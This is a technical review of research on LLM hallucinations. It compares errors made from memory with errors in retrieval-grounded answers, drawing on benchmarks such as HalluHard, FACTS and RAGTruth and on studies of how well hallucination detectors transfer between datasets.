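ReDeEP, a detector that Sun and colleagues presented in 2025, tries to measure both influences from inside the model. For the passage, it uses attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier text. According to *LUMINA*, ReDeEP compares the word the model is writing with the words in the passage to which certain heads attend most, and measures how similar they are. For internal knowledge, it measures how much certain feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, change the model's prediction. ReDeEP treats an answer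 as suspicious if it draws little on the passage and a lot on those layers. The choice of heads and layers has to be tuned for each model and dataset.

*LUMINA* avoids this tuning with two measures that use the whole model. To measure context use, C, it compares the model's predictions for the next word given the retrieved passages, d, with its predictions given random passages, d′. In the default setting, the formula simplifies to

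C = ½ ‖μ(d) − μ(d′)‖²

where μ is the average of the vectors that represent the possible next words, scaled to length one and weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the passage about the Kestrel Bridge says 1931. If the model is about to write "1947" and would be just as likely to do so after a passage about penguins, C is close to zero.

Memory use, M, depends on how late the prediction forms. After each layer, one can read off which word the model would write if it stopped there. If the final word becomes likely only in the last layers, LUMINA takes this as a sign that the model has added a lot from its own knowledge. The score for each token is

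score = λ × M − (1 − λ) × C

where λ sets the balance, and an answer's score is the average over its tokens.

The researchers checked both measures on *RAGTruth* prompts with Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. As expected, context use was higher with passages than without, and higher in summaries than in question answering. Memory use was higher without passages, and higher in business descriptions than in summaries. All four differences were statistically significant in every model, but with more than 65,000 tokens, even tiny differences would be. A measure of something else, such as how predictable the text is, might show the same differences.

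LUMINA detected hallucinations with an AUROC above 0.9 for all models on HalluRAG, another set of RAG errors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance. LUMINA performed up to 13% better than earlier methods of the same type. The hallucinations did tend to combine low context use with high memory use.

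That is decent evidence that overreliance on memory is associated with faithfulness errors in small models, at least when the passages are relevant, correct and sufficient, as LUMINA assumes. LUMINA also seems less suited to detecting misreadings. In *RAGTruth*, a model described a restaurant that is always crowded as being in a crowded area. That phrase depends heavily on the passage, so C could well be high even though the answer is wrong.

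In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each answer in the question-answering part of *RAGTruth* was copied word for word from the passages. Models that copied more had fewer hallucinations, but the comparison covered only six models, so it could be that the better ones also happened to copy more.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained small models on 365 examples to prefer answers that quote the passages. On *FaithEval*'s counterfactual questions, the retrained Llama 3 8B gave the answer that the text supported 92.8% of the time, against 80.2% for the best competing method. Their analysis suggests that training barely changed how the model handles the passage and mainly reduced its confidence in its memorized knowledge. If so, developers can adjust the balance between passage and memory with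 little data. But the answers scored as correct here are false, as with the branch that floats because wood is magnetic. A model that relies more on its passages will make fewer faithfulness errors but more factuality errors when the passages are wrong.

### What kinds of error to expect

Errors made without a source should be concentrated on rare facts and on questions that approach a fact from an unusual direction. They should often be plausible answers of the right type, as in PsiloQA, because a model that has learned the pattern but can't recall the fact will still complete it with something.

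When a model has good passages to work from, a fact's rarity should matter less, since the model can read an obscure date as easily as a famous one. The remaining errors should be misreadings, unsupported additions and cases where the model's memory overrides the text. *RAGTruth* fits this only loosely, because most of its errors are unsupported additions. Open conflict between passage and memory may therefore account for a fairly small share of grounded errors.

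Some errors should occur with or without a source. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, although the prompt contained the word. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model of the task, because DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. The many errors on TRIVIA+ questions that need counting or arithmetic may have a similar cause, and passages do little to prevent them. Right-or-wrong grading also still gives models an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing useful.

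The two kinds of error overlap most clearly when a retrieved passage lacks the answer. If the passage gives the Kestrel Bridge's length and cost but not its date, a model that supplies a year is doing what it would do without a passage. The passage may also help it remember. Calderon and colleagues test for stored facts by giving a model an article that stops just before the answer, and models could complete many facts this way that they couldn't recall from a bare question. A retrieved passage that covers the subject but lacks the answer is a similar prompt, so it could make both correct and incorrect additions more likely.

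An error such as "1947" could plausibly come from the same process in both kinds of dataset. But grounded datasets also count true statements as errors when they aren't in the source, so they can include facts the model recalled correctly, which a collection of no-context errors should leave out.

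## The same models tested with and without sources

Hu and colleagues compared models with and without passages, but the questions also differed between the two settings. A cleaner experiment asks the same model the same questions with and without search. Even then, a lower error rate with search could mean that search corrected wrong answers, replaced one kind of error with another, or changed how often the model abstained.

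### Short questions and familiar subjects

Search helps most with short factual questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o got 38% of SimpleQA right from memory, while GPT-4o Search Preview, which searches the web, got 90%. GPT-5-thinking with search got 95.1%. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so scores can hardly go higher. According to *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, a page that collects published results, leaderboard scores above 90% typically come from models with browsing or other tools.

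We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the new right answers replaced wrong ones or abstentions, but we can estimate this for GPT-5. In Kalai and colleagues' test without search, GPT-5 got 49% of questions right and scored 0.05 with a point deducted for each wrong answer, so it got about 44% wrong and abstained on 7%. With search, wrong answers and abstentions together came to less than 5%, so most of the gain must have come from fewer wrong answers. The two tests may have used different settings for GPT-5, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

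Search had fewer errors to fix in long answers on well-documented subjects. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking with and without browsing on LongFact and FActScore, two benchmarks that check long answers claim by claim. It reports that the model's error rate fell with browsing from 1.1% to 0.7% and from 1.4% to 0.8% on the two halves of LongFact, and from 3.7% to 1.0% on FActScore.

Some comparisons assume the result they are meant to test. *LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, asked models about US Supreme Court cases from that year, with and without search. It reports that without search, every model gave false facts every time. But the prompt for the model that analysed the answers already called the no-search answer "incorrect" and the search answer "grounded". The comparison can show what invented case law looks like, but not how much search helps, because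 nobody checked the answers that used search.

### How HalluHard works

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because short-answer tests have become too easy for models with search. On HalluHard, gpt-5-thinking without search has an average hallucination rate of 64.8%, compared with 1–4% in OpenAI's tests. HalluHard's questions are harder, but it also uses a different standard.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions in four domains:

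- **Law (250):** 200 of these come from Magesh and colleagues' 2025 study of commercial AI tools for legal research. A language model wrote the other 50 from past California bar exams.
- **Research (250):** GPT-5-mini wrote these from the abstracts of papers published by 2023. Half of the papers have between 5 and 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000.
- **Medicine (250):** GPT-5-mini wrote these from published clinical guidelines.
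- **Coding (200):** These cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular way of keeping a cluster of computers in sync.

After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. In the first three domains, every question includes an instruction to cite sources where the answer relies on them.

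The judge then takes up to five claims from each answer, each with its citation. It searches for the cited source, opens web pages and PDFs, and searches again if it hasn't found enough, up to five times. It gives separate verdicts on the reference, which fails if the source doesn't exist or any detail in the citation is wrong, and on the content, which fails if the source doesn't fully support the claim. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper. The reference passed, but the content failed because the paper says answers should not change over time.

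A claim counts as a hallucination if either verdict is a fail:

Hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims extracted and checked

For coding, the judge instead marks the whole answer as a hallucination if the code installs, imports or calls anything that doesn't exist. HalluHard's average therefore combines the share of hallucinated claims in the other three areas with the share of hallucinated answers in coding.

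To test the judge, two postgraduates independently labelled more than 120 claims about research papers. They agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. The judge agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time on content and 97% of the time on references. The judge is accurate enough to detect large effects, but differences of a few points between models mean little.

The citation rule makes the no-search condition unusually demanding because a model without search has to cite sources from memory, and the judge checks its claims against texts it couldn't open. A true statement with the wrong year in its citation counts as a hallucination, so the no-search rates include citation errors as well as false statements. They probably make search look more useful than it would be for people who don't ask for citations.

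### Where search helped and where it didn't

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. They left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
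| Medicine (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding (answers) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. Most of the improvement came from the research and medical questions, which were written from specific documents that a search might find.

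The rate went up with search in two cells. Opus did 3.3 points worse on coding, over 600 answers in each condition, and GPT-5.2-thinking did 2.1 points worse on law, over at most 1,500 claims. Differences this small could easily be chance. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions also varied by almost eight points between low, medium and high reasoning effort, in no consistent order. So search probably made little difference in these two cells.

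Search didn't help Opus with code, which is a bit surprising because it halved GPT-5.2-thinking's rate. Opus did worse mainly in Elixir, the least familiar of the four languages to most programmers, where its rate rose from 23% to 32%. In R its rate didn't change. Perhaps Opus searched less often for coding questions, or used the results to write longer programs with more opportunities for error. The legal result is easier to understand, because many of the questions ask the model to apply a rule to a set of facts, and a search can find a case without helping the model state correctly what the court decided.

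### From invented sources to unsupported claims

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report reference failures and content failures separately. With search, the share of references that failed fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

These categories overlap because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check, so subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate leaves the rate of claims whose cited source exists but doesn't support them.

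| Out of 100 claims on research questions | Bad reference | Genuine source, unsupported claim | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no search | 39 | 45 | 16 |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6 | 46 | 47 |

With search, Opus made fewer errors of both kinds. GPT-5.2-thinking cited far fewer bad references, but almost half of its claims cited a genuine source that didn't support them, with or without search. This type of error made up 63% of its hallucinations without search and 88% with it. The claims differed between the two tests, so one can't tell whether search replaced invented sources with supporting ones or with genuine ones that didn't support the claim.

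Grounded datasets such as *RAGTruth* collect this kind of error. A collection of errors made without search would contain many invented papers, which are rare once the model can search.

The difference between the two models may partly reflect the sources they chose. Fan and colleagues note that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2-thinking may therefore have read an abstract and filled in the details from memory. If so, its remaining errors come partly from parametric knowledge, even though it had a source. Opus may have done better partly because encyclopedia articles are easier to read and cite accurately, not because it is more careful.

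The comparison is most controlled for the opening questions, because follow-ups depend on the conversation so far. From the second turn onwards, the questions differ between a model with search and the same model without it. HalluHard also doesn't show whether search changed how often the models abstained, because the judge leaves out hedges and admissions of ignorance when it extracts claims.

### A model's own answers as a source

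By the second turn, even a model without search has its earlier answers in context. In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own mistakes, because the same wrong citations often reappeared in later answers. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first answers (20%), while Opus repeated 10 of 256.

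The two kinds of error overlap slightly but directly when a model repeats a citation it invented. The model first produces the citation from memory. A turn later the citation is in the prompt, so repeating it is faithful to that text but still false. PsiloQA and SimpleQA can't contain such errors because each question stands alone.

Repetition can't explain the whole trend, at least for Opus, which repeated few of its mistakes. Follow-up questions may also be harder, since they tend to ask for more detail. The trend was the opposite in coding. Conversations often began with a request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the models fewer chances to invent libraries.

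### Rare things and invented things

High hallucination rates on HalluHard could mean that models make things up freely, or that they struggle with details they half know. Fan and colleagues tested which was true with 350 short questions. In art and research, they asked the same types of question about real but obscure items and about nonexistent ones. One question asks for the dimensions of *Surface 6* by Abir Karmakar, a real work from a local gallery. Another asks which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte, an invented artist.

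Models tended to abstain on the invented items but give wrong answers about the rare ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a rare item leaves some trace in the training data, so a guess might be right, whereas an invented one leaves none. The pattern fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that grading rewards guessing, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that models recognise a name and take that as a sign they know the details. Both explanations predict more wrong answers about rare items, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

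The result probably also depends on how convincing the invented items are. In *HalluLens*, models were much more likely to accept invented species with plausible Latin names than invented bookshops. They may treat an invented artist with a rather literary title more like the bookshops. With current models, questions about rare facts are still likely to yield more no-context errors for a dataset than questions about invented items.

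Reasoning had mixed effects on abstention. GPT-5.2-thinking abstained considerably more than GPT-5.2, especially on rare items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. Fan and colleagues recommend search for rare facts in particular. This makes sense because these facts are usually written down somewhere, even if the model can't recall them.

### When the passages lack the answer

Search doesn't always find the right text. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, therefore separated errors that models make with good passages from errors they make when the passages don't contain the answer. They define the distinction without using the correct answer. If Q is the question and C the supplied text, then

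C is sufficient for Q if and only if there is an A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given C

A passage saying that Ali lives in Paris isn't sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a passage that misprints the Kestrel Bridge's opening year as 1913 is still sufficient to answer when the bridge opened. A passage that gives only the bridge's length and cost isn't.

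Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. They then used the model to sort questions from three datasets. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55% of the questions came with insufficient passages, even though the passages are part of the dataset.

When the passages contained enough information to answer the question, larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered well but still made some errors. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often gave wrong answers or abstained even with those passages. Better search would therefore not remove all errors.

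When the passages lacked enough information, models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially when a question required several facts. These answers still had citations and looked researched, which may make their errors harder to notice than errors in unsourced answers from memory.

Unexpectedly, leading models still correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Parametric knowledge explains only part of this result. Many correct answers remained after Joren and colleagues removed the questions that the model could answer without passages. So a passage can help even if it doesn't contain the answer. It may supply one of the facts that the question requires, or help the model recall something it couldn't recall from the question alone, as Calderon and colleagues' results would suggest. The Gemini model that sorted these cases may also have misclassified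 some of them.

Under the faithfulness rule, many of these correct answers would count as errors. Forcing a model to abstain whenever the passages are insufficient would also lose them. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small separate model to control when the main model answered, based on the main model's confidence and whether the passages seemed sufficient. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%. Fine-tuning the main model worked less well. Mistral abstained more often but also gave fewer correct answers.

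These experiments used models from 2024, and newer ones may abstain more sensibly.

### Memory, search and documents in FACTS

HalluHard compares only two models with and without search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 models on separate question sets for memory, search and supplied documents. It also includes a part on images, which matters less here.

| Part | What the model can use | Example | Questions |
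|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Memory only | Who played harmonica on *The Rockford Files* theme song? | 2,104 |
| Search | The same web search tool for every model | Of all the films written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, which came out first? | 1,884 |
| Grounding | A supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens | What did the First Circuit conclude? (from a text about medical marijuana law) | Not comparable, as answers are long |

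Both short-answer sets are hard by design. For the memory part, the researchers started from questions that reflect what users ask and kept only those that five open models all got wrong. For the search part, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search.

In the grounding part, the prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge each answer. An answer counts as inaccurate if it contains even one unsupported claim or avoids the user's question. The second rule stops models from scoring well by saying very little.

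For the other two parts, Cheng and colleagues report both accuracy and abstentions, which leaves the wrong answers as the remainder.

| Share of all questions | Memory: wrong | Memory: abstained | Search: wrong | Search: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 31% | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% | 14% | 10% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 5% | 19% | 22% |
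| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% | 10% | 23% |

The two parts use different questions, so the table can't show how search affected any particular answer. All 15 models had a lower share of wrong answers in the search part, but eight abstained less often there and seven abstained more. GPT-5 mini abstained on two thirds of the memory questions, so for a model like this, search mostly supplies answers to questions it would otherwise decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered nearly all the memory questions but abstained on a fifth of the search questions, perhaps because an unsuccessful search makes it obvious that an answer is missing.

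Search also narrows the accuracy gap between models. Accuracy ranged from 16% to 76% when models answered from memory, and from 60% to 84% when they used search. Grok 4 Fast rose from 16%, the lowest score from memory, to 67% with search.

### Whether the rankings agree

If one underlying ability determined how often a model errs, the three parts should rank models in a similar order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed orders. The correlations calculated from Cheng and colleagues' scores are low.

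| Parts compared | All 15 models | Without Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and grounding | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Memory and search | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Grounding and search | 0.04 | 0.54 |

The second column shows how much depends on two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came first and second on grounding but thirteenth and last on search. The benchmark's design may have contributed to this gap. The search part excludes questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory, and two of its four subsets also exclude questions that a Gemini model could answer with search. On grounding, the judges were a Gemini model and GPT-5, and the top four places went to three Gemini models and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues used two judges because models tend to favour their own output, but this wouldn't remove any preference each judge has for its own model family.

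Without those two models, search scores correlate moderately with both grounding and memory scores. With 13 models, even a correlation of 0.54 could be due to chance. The grounding scores are also noisy. In a test on 320 answers with human labels, the two judges had F1 scores of only 0.46 and 0.50 for identifying ungrounded answers. This noise lowers correlations, so the real agreement is probably somewhat higher than in the table.

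The link between memory and grounding is weak in both columns, and some models show gaps between the two that are too large to be noise. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on both memory and search but fourteenth on grounding, where it scored 36%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 31% on memory but 62% on grounding.

Progress in one setting doesn't guarantee progress in another. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on search and 35% fewer on memory, but its accuracy on grounding was lower, at 69.0% compared with 74.2%. If the newer model knows more, it may also be more inclined to add things that the document doesn't mention. That would fit the idea that parametric knowledge competes with the supplied text, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

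HalluHard shows a similar reversal. GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower average hallucination rate than Opus 4.5 when neither model could search, but a higher one when both could. A company using a no-context test to choose between them for a search product would have picked the one that hallucinated more with search.

By March 2026, newer models had taken the lead on parts of the FACTS leaderboard, but no model led on all three of grounding, search and memory. According to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, GPT-5.2 was first on grounding (76%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first on search (86%) and memory (79%).

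## Whether detectors trained on one kind of error catch the other

A model's scores with and without sources show how often it errs in each setting, but not whether the errors are alike. Detectors can test this more directly. If a detector trained only on errors made without a source also catches errors in retrieval-grounded answers, the two kinds of error must share some features it can detect.

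A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because two datasets can also differ in how many answers are wrong, how long the answers are and how much text the labels mark around an error. Any of these differences can make a detector fail even if the errors are of the same kind. *CHORD* (2026), which covers seven datasets, similarly warns that a detector that transfers to only one type of data may be exploiting quirks of the task.

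### How to read an F1 score

Most of these comparisons use F1, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged answers that are wrong) with recall (R, the share of wrong answers the detector flags).

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B to detect errors in the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*. The fine-tuned model had a precision of 0.644, a recall of 0.700 and an F1 of 0.671.

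F1 also depends on how common errors are. A detector that flags every answer has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of wrong answers, p. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 if half the answers are wrong. The table compares this baseline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to judge the answers, and Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on each dataset in turn. The shares of wrong answers for the last two datasets follow from the precision, recall and accuracy that Chen and colleagues report.

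| Test set | Kind of error | Share wrong | F1 if everything is flagged | Claude as judge | Fine-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Induced | 50% | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.996 |
| *RAGTruth* (question answering) | Natural | about 18% | about 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | about 35% | about 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The fine-tuned detector has almost the same F1 on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, but the RAGTruth score is more impressive because it is more than twice the baseline. The higher share of wrong answers in HaluEval raises every detector's score, but it can't explain a score of 0.996.

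### What a detector can learn from induced errors

ChatGPT wrote most of HaluEval's errors on request. In this method, which *HaluEval* (2023) calls "sampling-then-filtering," ChatGPT generates a range of false answers and a second step filters them for quality. Chen and colleagues used the question-answering part, which draws on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts.

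According to *HaluEval*, the false answers look very similar to the correct ones. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) reports that ChatGPT was right only 62.6% of the time when asked to recognise them in the original experiments. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.5% and the fine-tuned Mistral scored 99.6%. Training therefore seems to help a detector pick up some pattern that a capable model misses when it only reads the answers.

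One possible explanation is that ChatGPT wrote the false answers in this part of HaluEval, while the correct ones are HotpotQA's reference answers. A detector could get a nearly perfect score by learning to recognise ChatGPT's style, without checking any facts. Chen and colleagues also mapped the samples so that similar texts lie close together. On this map, HaluEval's false answers are separate from its correct ones, while in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ the two are mixed.

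This is good evidence that HaluEval is too easy as a test, but Chen and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same dataset and left tests across datasets to future work. Their results therefore don't show how the HaluEval detector would do on natural errors, although it would presumably do badly if it had learned to recognise ChatGPT's style.

Detectors trained on induced errors can sometimes catch genuine ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) inserted errors into peer reviews of scientific papers, trained a Qwen model to find them, and tested it on 1,161 real reviews in which people had identified 20 genuine errors. The detector caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the correct material. If that rate is per review, there would be about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of the flagged reviews would contain an error. That might be acceptable if someone checks every flag. The result is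 weak evidence about chatbots, because reviewers made these errors, rather than models answering questions.

Induced errors are still attractive when natural ones are scarce. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) used a language model to write false answers for training detectors in languages including Icelandic and Danish.

### Long passages

All of Chen and colleagues' detectors had lower scores on TRIVIA+ answers with long passages.

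| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude as judge | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Part of this fall occurs because F1 tends to be lower when errors are rarer, and the answers with long passages had fewer marked errors (28%, against 40% for the shortest). A detector that caught the same share of errors and raised false alarms at the same rate in both groups would still lose about 0.09 in F1. Claude lost roughly that much, so there is little sign that long passages made it less reliable.

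The fine-tuned detector lost 0.22, which suggests that it really is worse at checking long passages. This matters for transfer because PsiloQA's passages are short Wikipedia extracts, while a RAG product may give its model many pages. A detector could fail on the product's answers because of length alone.

### Training on PsiloQA or on RAGTruth

Rykov and colleagues compared no-context and retrieval-grounded training data. They fine-tuned three copies of mmBERT-base, a multilingual model with 307 million parameters that processes text but doesn't generate it, to mark wrong words. They trained one copy on the English part of PsiloQA, one on the question-answering part of *RAGTruth* and one on both, using the same training settings for all three.

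They tested the copies on English answers from Mu-SHROOM, on HalluEntity, which has 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, and on FAVA-Bench, which has longer answers to open questions. Each cell gives IoU, then AP, in percent.

| Test set | Trained on *RAGTruth* | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM | 40.3 / 46.5 | 58.5 / 70.2 | 55.9 / 67.3 |
| HalluEntity | 28.1 / 40.9 | 30.8 / 56.3 | 25.5 / 63.4 |
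| FAVA-Bench | 14.5 / 18.6 | 14.3 / 23.1 | 14.9 / 17.4 |

PsiloQA was much better training data for Mu-SHROOM. On HalluEntity, it improved AP by 15 points but IoU by less than 3, so the detector got better at ranking suspicious text but only slightly better at marking where it starts and ends. On FAVA-Bench, IoU didn't improve at all, and every version of the detector did poorly.

Models produced the answers in all three test sets without a source text. The experiment therefore shows that no-context errors can be better training data for finding other no-context errors, which isn't very surprising. It doesn't show how well a detector trained on PsiloQA would work on a RAG product, because Rykov and colleagues didn't test on *RAGTruth* or any other retrieval-grounded dataset in this comparison.

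The amount of training data also differed. *RAGTruth*'s question-answering part has 5,034 training answers, of which roughly 1,600 contain errors. Rykov and colleagues put the English part of PsiloQA at nearly 23,000 samples, but their counts for the individual English models add up to only about 11,700. Depending on which total is right, PsiloQA has about seven or fourteen times as many training answers with errors as *RAGTruth*. They acknowledge that PsiloQA's size might explain its advantage.

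Dataset size is probably not the whole explanation, though. The copy trained on both datasets had the most data, yet it did slightly worse on Mu-SHROOM than the copy trained on PsiloQA alone. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but the extra grounded examples didn't help much.

PsiloQA has a further advantage on Mu-SHROOM because the two datasets share answering models, and a detector could learn patterns specific to those models' answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) provides some evidence that this advantage isn't decisive, since detectors trained on one model's answers worked well on answers from four others. However, those detectors use a model's internal states, while mmBERT uses only the text. The gains were smaller on HalluEntity and FAVA-Bench, whose answers come from other models, as one would expect if familiarity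 with the models helped. But those datasets also contain longer texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### A RAGTruth detector on PsiloQA

LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) is a widely tested detector for retrieval-grounded answers. It processes the passages, question and answer together and estimates the probability that each answer token is unsupported. It then joins neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into a marked span.

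Kovács and Recski trained it on all three *RAGTruth* tasks. In one training example, the passage says that the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, but the answer says "highest 75%". The detector has to compare the answer closely with the passage to catch this error, because the wrong words all appear in the passage. The larger version, with 396 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.79 on *RAGTruth* when deciding whether a whole answer contained an error, and 0.59 when marking the exact text.

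Rykov and colleagues tested the smaller version on PsiloQA. They also trained its base model, ModernBERT-base, on PsiloQA with the same training settings. The comparison is therefore fairly well controlled, although the amounts of training data again differ.

| Detector, tested on English PsiloQA | Training data | IoU | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect (base) | *RAGTruth*, all tasks | 43.3% | 54.2% |
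| ModernBERT-base | PsiloQA, all languages | 68.2% | 81.6% |

LettuceDetect's IoU may be no better than that of a rule that marks every character. Rykov and colleagues also tested three measures of the answering model's uncertainty, choosing a threshold for each language. All three have the same IoU in English, 45.69%, although their AP scores differ, most likely because each threshold was so low that the method marked the entire answer. If so, about 46% of the text in an average answer is wrong, and marking every character would score two points higher than LettuceDetect.

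AP is a fairer measure here because it doesn't depend on the threshold. A random ranking of the characters would score about 46%, roughly the share of text that is wrong, so LettuceDetect's 54% shows only a modest ability to tell wrong words from right ones. Training on grounded errors seems to have carried over only slightly to PsiloQA.

### The reverse direction

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) comes closest to testing transfer in both directions. Huang and Lane ran the same detectors on six human-labeled datasets. The detectors included a ModernBERT-base model trained on English PsiloQA and the larger LettuceDetect. For answers that models had written without a source, GPT-5 searched for evidence to give the detectors.

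The scores can be misleading because Huang and Lane average F1 over answers. A correct answer appears to score 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. About 82% of the *RAGTruth* answers are correct, so a detector that never marked a word would score about 0.82. The last two rows of the table give estimated scores for marking no words and for marking every word, assuming that every Mu-SHROOM answer contains an error.

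| Detector | Mu-SHROOM, English (no source) | *RAGTruth* question answering (passages) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PsiloQA | 0.556 | 0.072 |
| LettuceDetect (large) | 0.463 | 0.833 |
| GPT-5-mini with a prompt | 0.642 | 0.603 |
| Mark nothing | 0 | about 0.82 |
| Mark every word | at most 0.49 | at most 0.07 |

Both detectors score much higher on the kind of data they were trained on, so they appear to transfer poorly. The PsiloQA detector, for example, falls from 0.556 to 0.072. But on the unfamiliar dataset, each detector does about as well as a rule that marks every word, and LettuceDetect's 0.833 on the dataset it was trained on is barely above the score for marking nothing.

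The PsiloQA detector's main problem on *RAGTruth* is false alarms. It scored only 0.072, so it must have marked something in more than nine out of ten correct answers. Huang and Lane attribute this to its training data. In that data, 96% of the English examples contain an error, so the detector had little training in leaving correct answers unmarked.

Differences in answer length may make this worse. Mu-SHROOM answers average 46 words, of which 16 are wrong, while RAGTruth answers average 132 words, of which 7 are wrong. PsiloQA's answers are often a single sentence built around one name or date. A detector could do well on them by marking whichever words answer the question, but the same approach would do very badly on a long answer that is mostly correct.

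All of this could happen even if the two kinds of error looked alike. The PsiloQA detector might rank *RAGTruth*'s wrong words fairly well and just need a higher threshold. Huang and Lane don't report AP, so we can't tell from their scores. LettuceDetect also has more than twice as many parameters as the PsiloQA detector. A fairer test would train the same model separately on each kind of dataset, using equal numbers of answers with the same share of errors and similar lengths, and report AP in both directions.

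Testing transfer in only one direction could be misleading, because transfer isn't always symmetric. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports scores for detectors trained and tested on several sets of medical questions. For the model BioMistral-7B, a detector trained on MedQA, a set of exam questions, scored 0.77 on artificial questions from PubMedQA, a set based on medical research. A detector trained on those PubMedQA questions scored only 0.47 on MedQA.

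The same averaging problem affects evidence about induced errors. The FAVA detector, trained on errors inserted into Wikipedia passages, scored 0.695 on the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, which is below the 0.82 for marking nothing. Its score therefore does not show that training on induced errors transfers to natural ones.

### When both datasets supply passages

Detectors also fail to transfer between grounded datasets, so their failure to transfer between no-context and grounded datasets is weaker evidence that the errors differ. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors that read a model's internal states. One simple detector for Llama 2 7B, trained on *RAGTruth*, had an AUROC of 0.80 on that dataset but only 0.51 on SQuAD, where models also answer questions from a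 supplied passage and chance is 0.5. Detectors trained on SQuAD did no better on *RAGTruth*.

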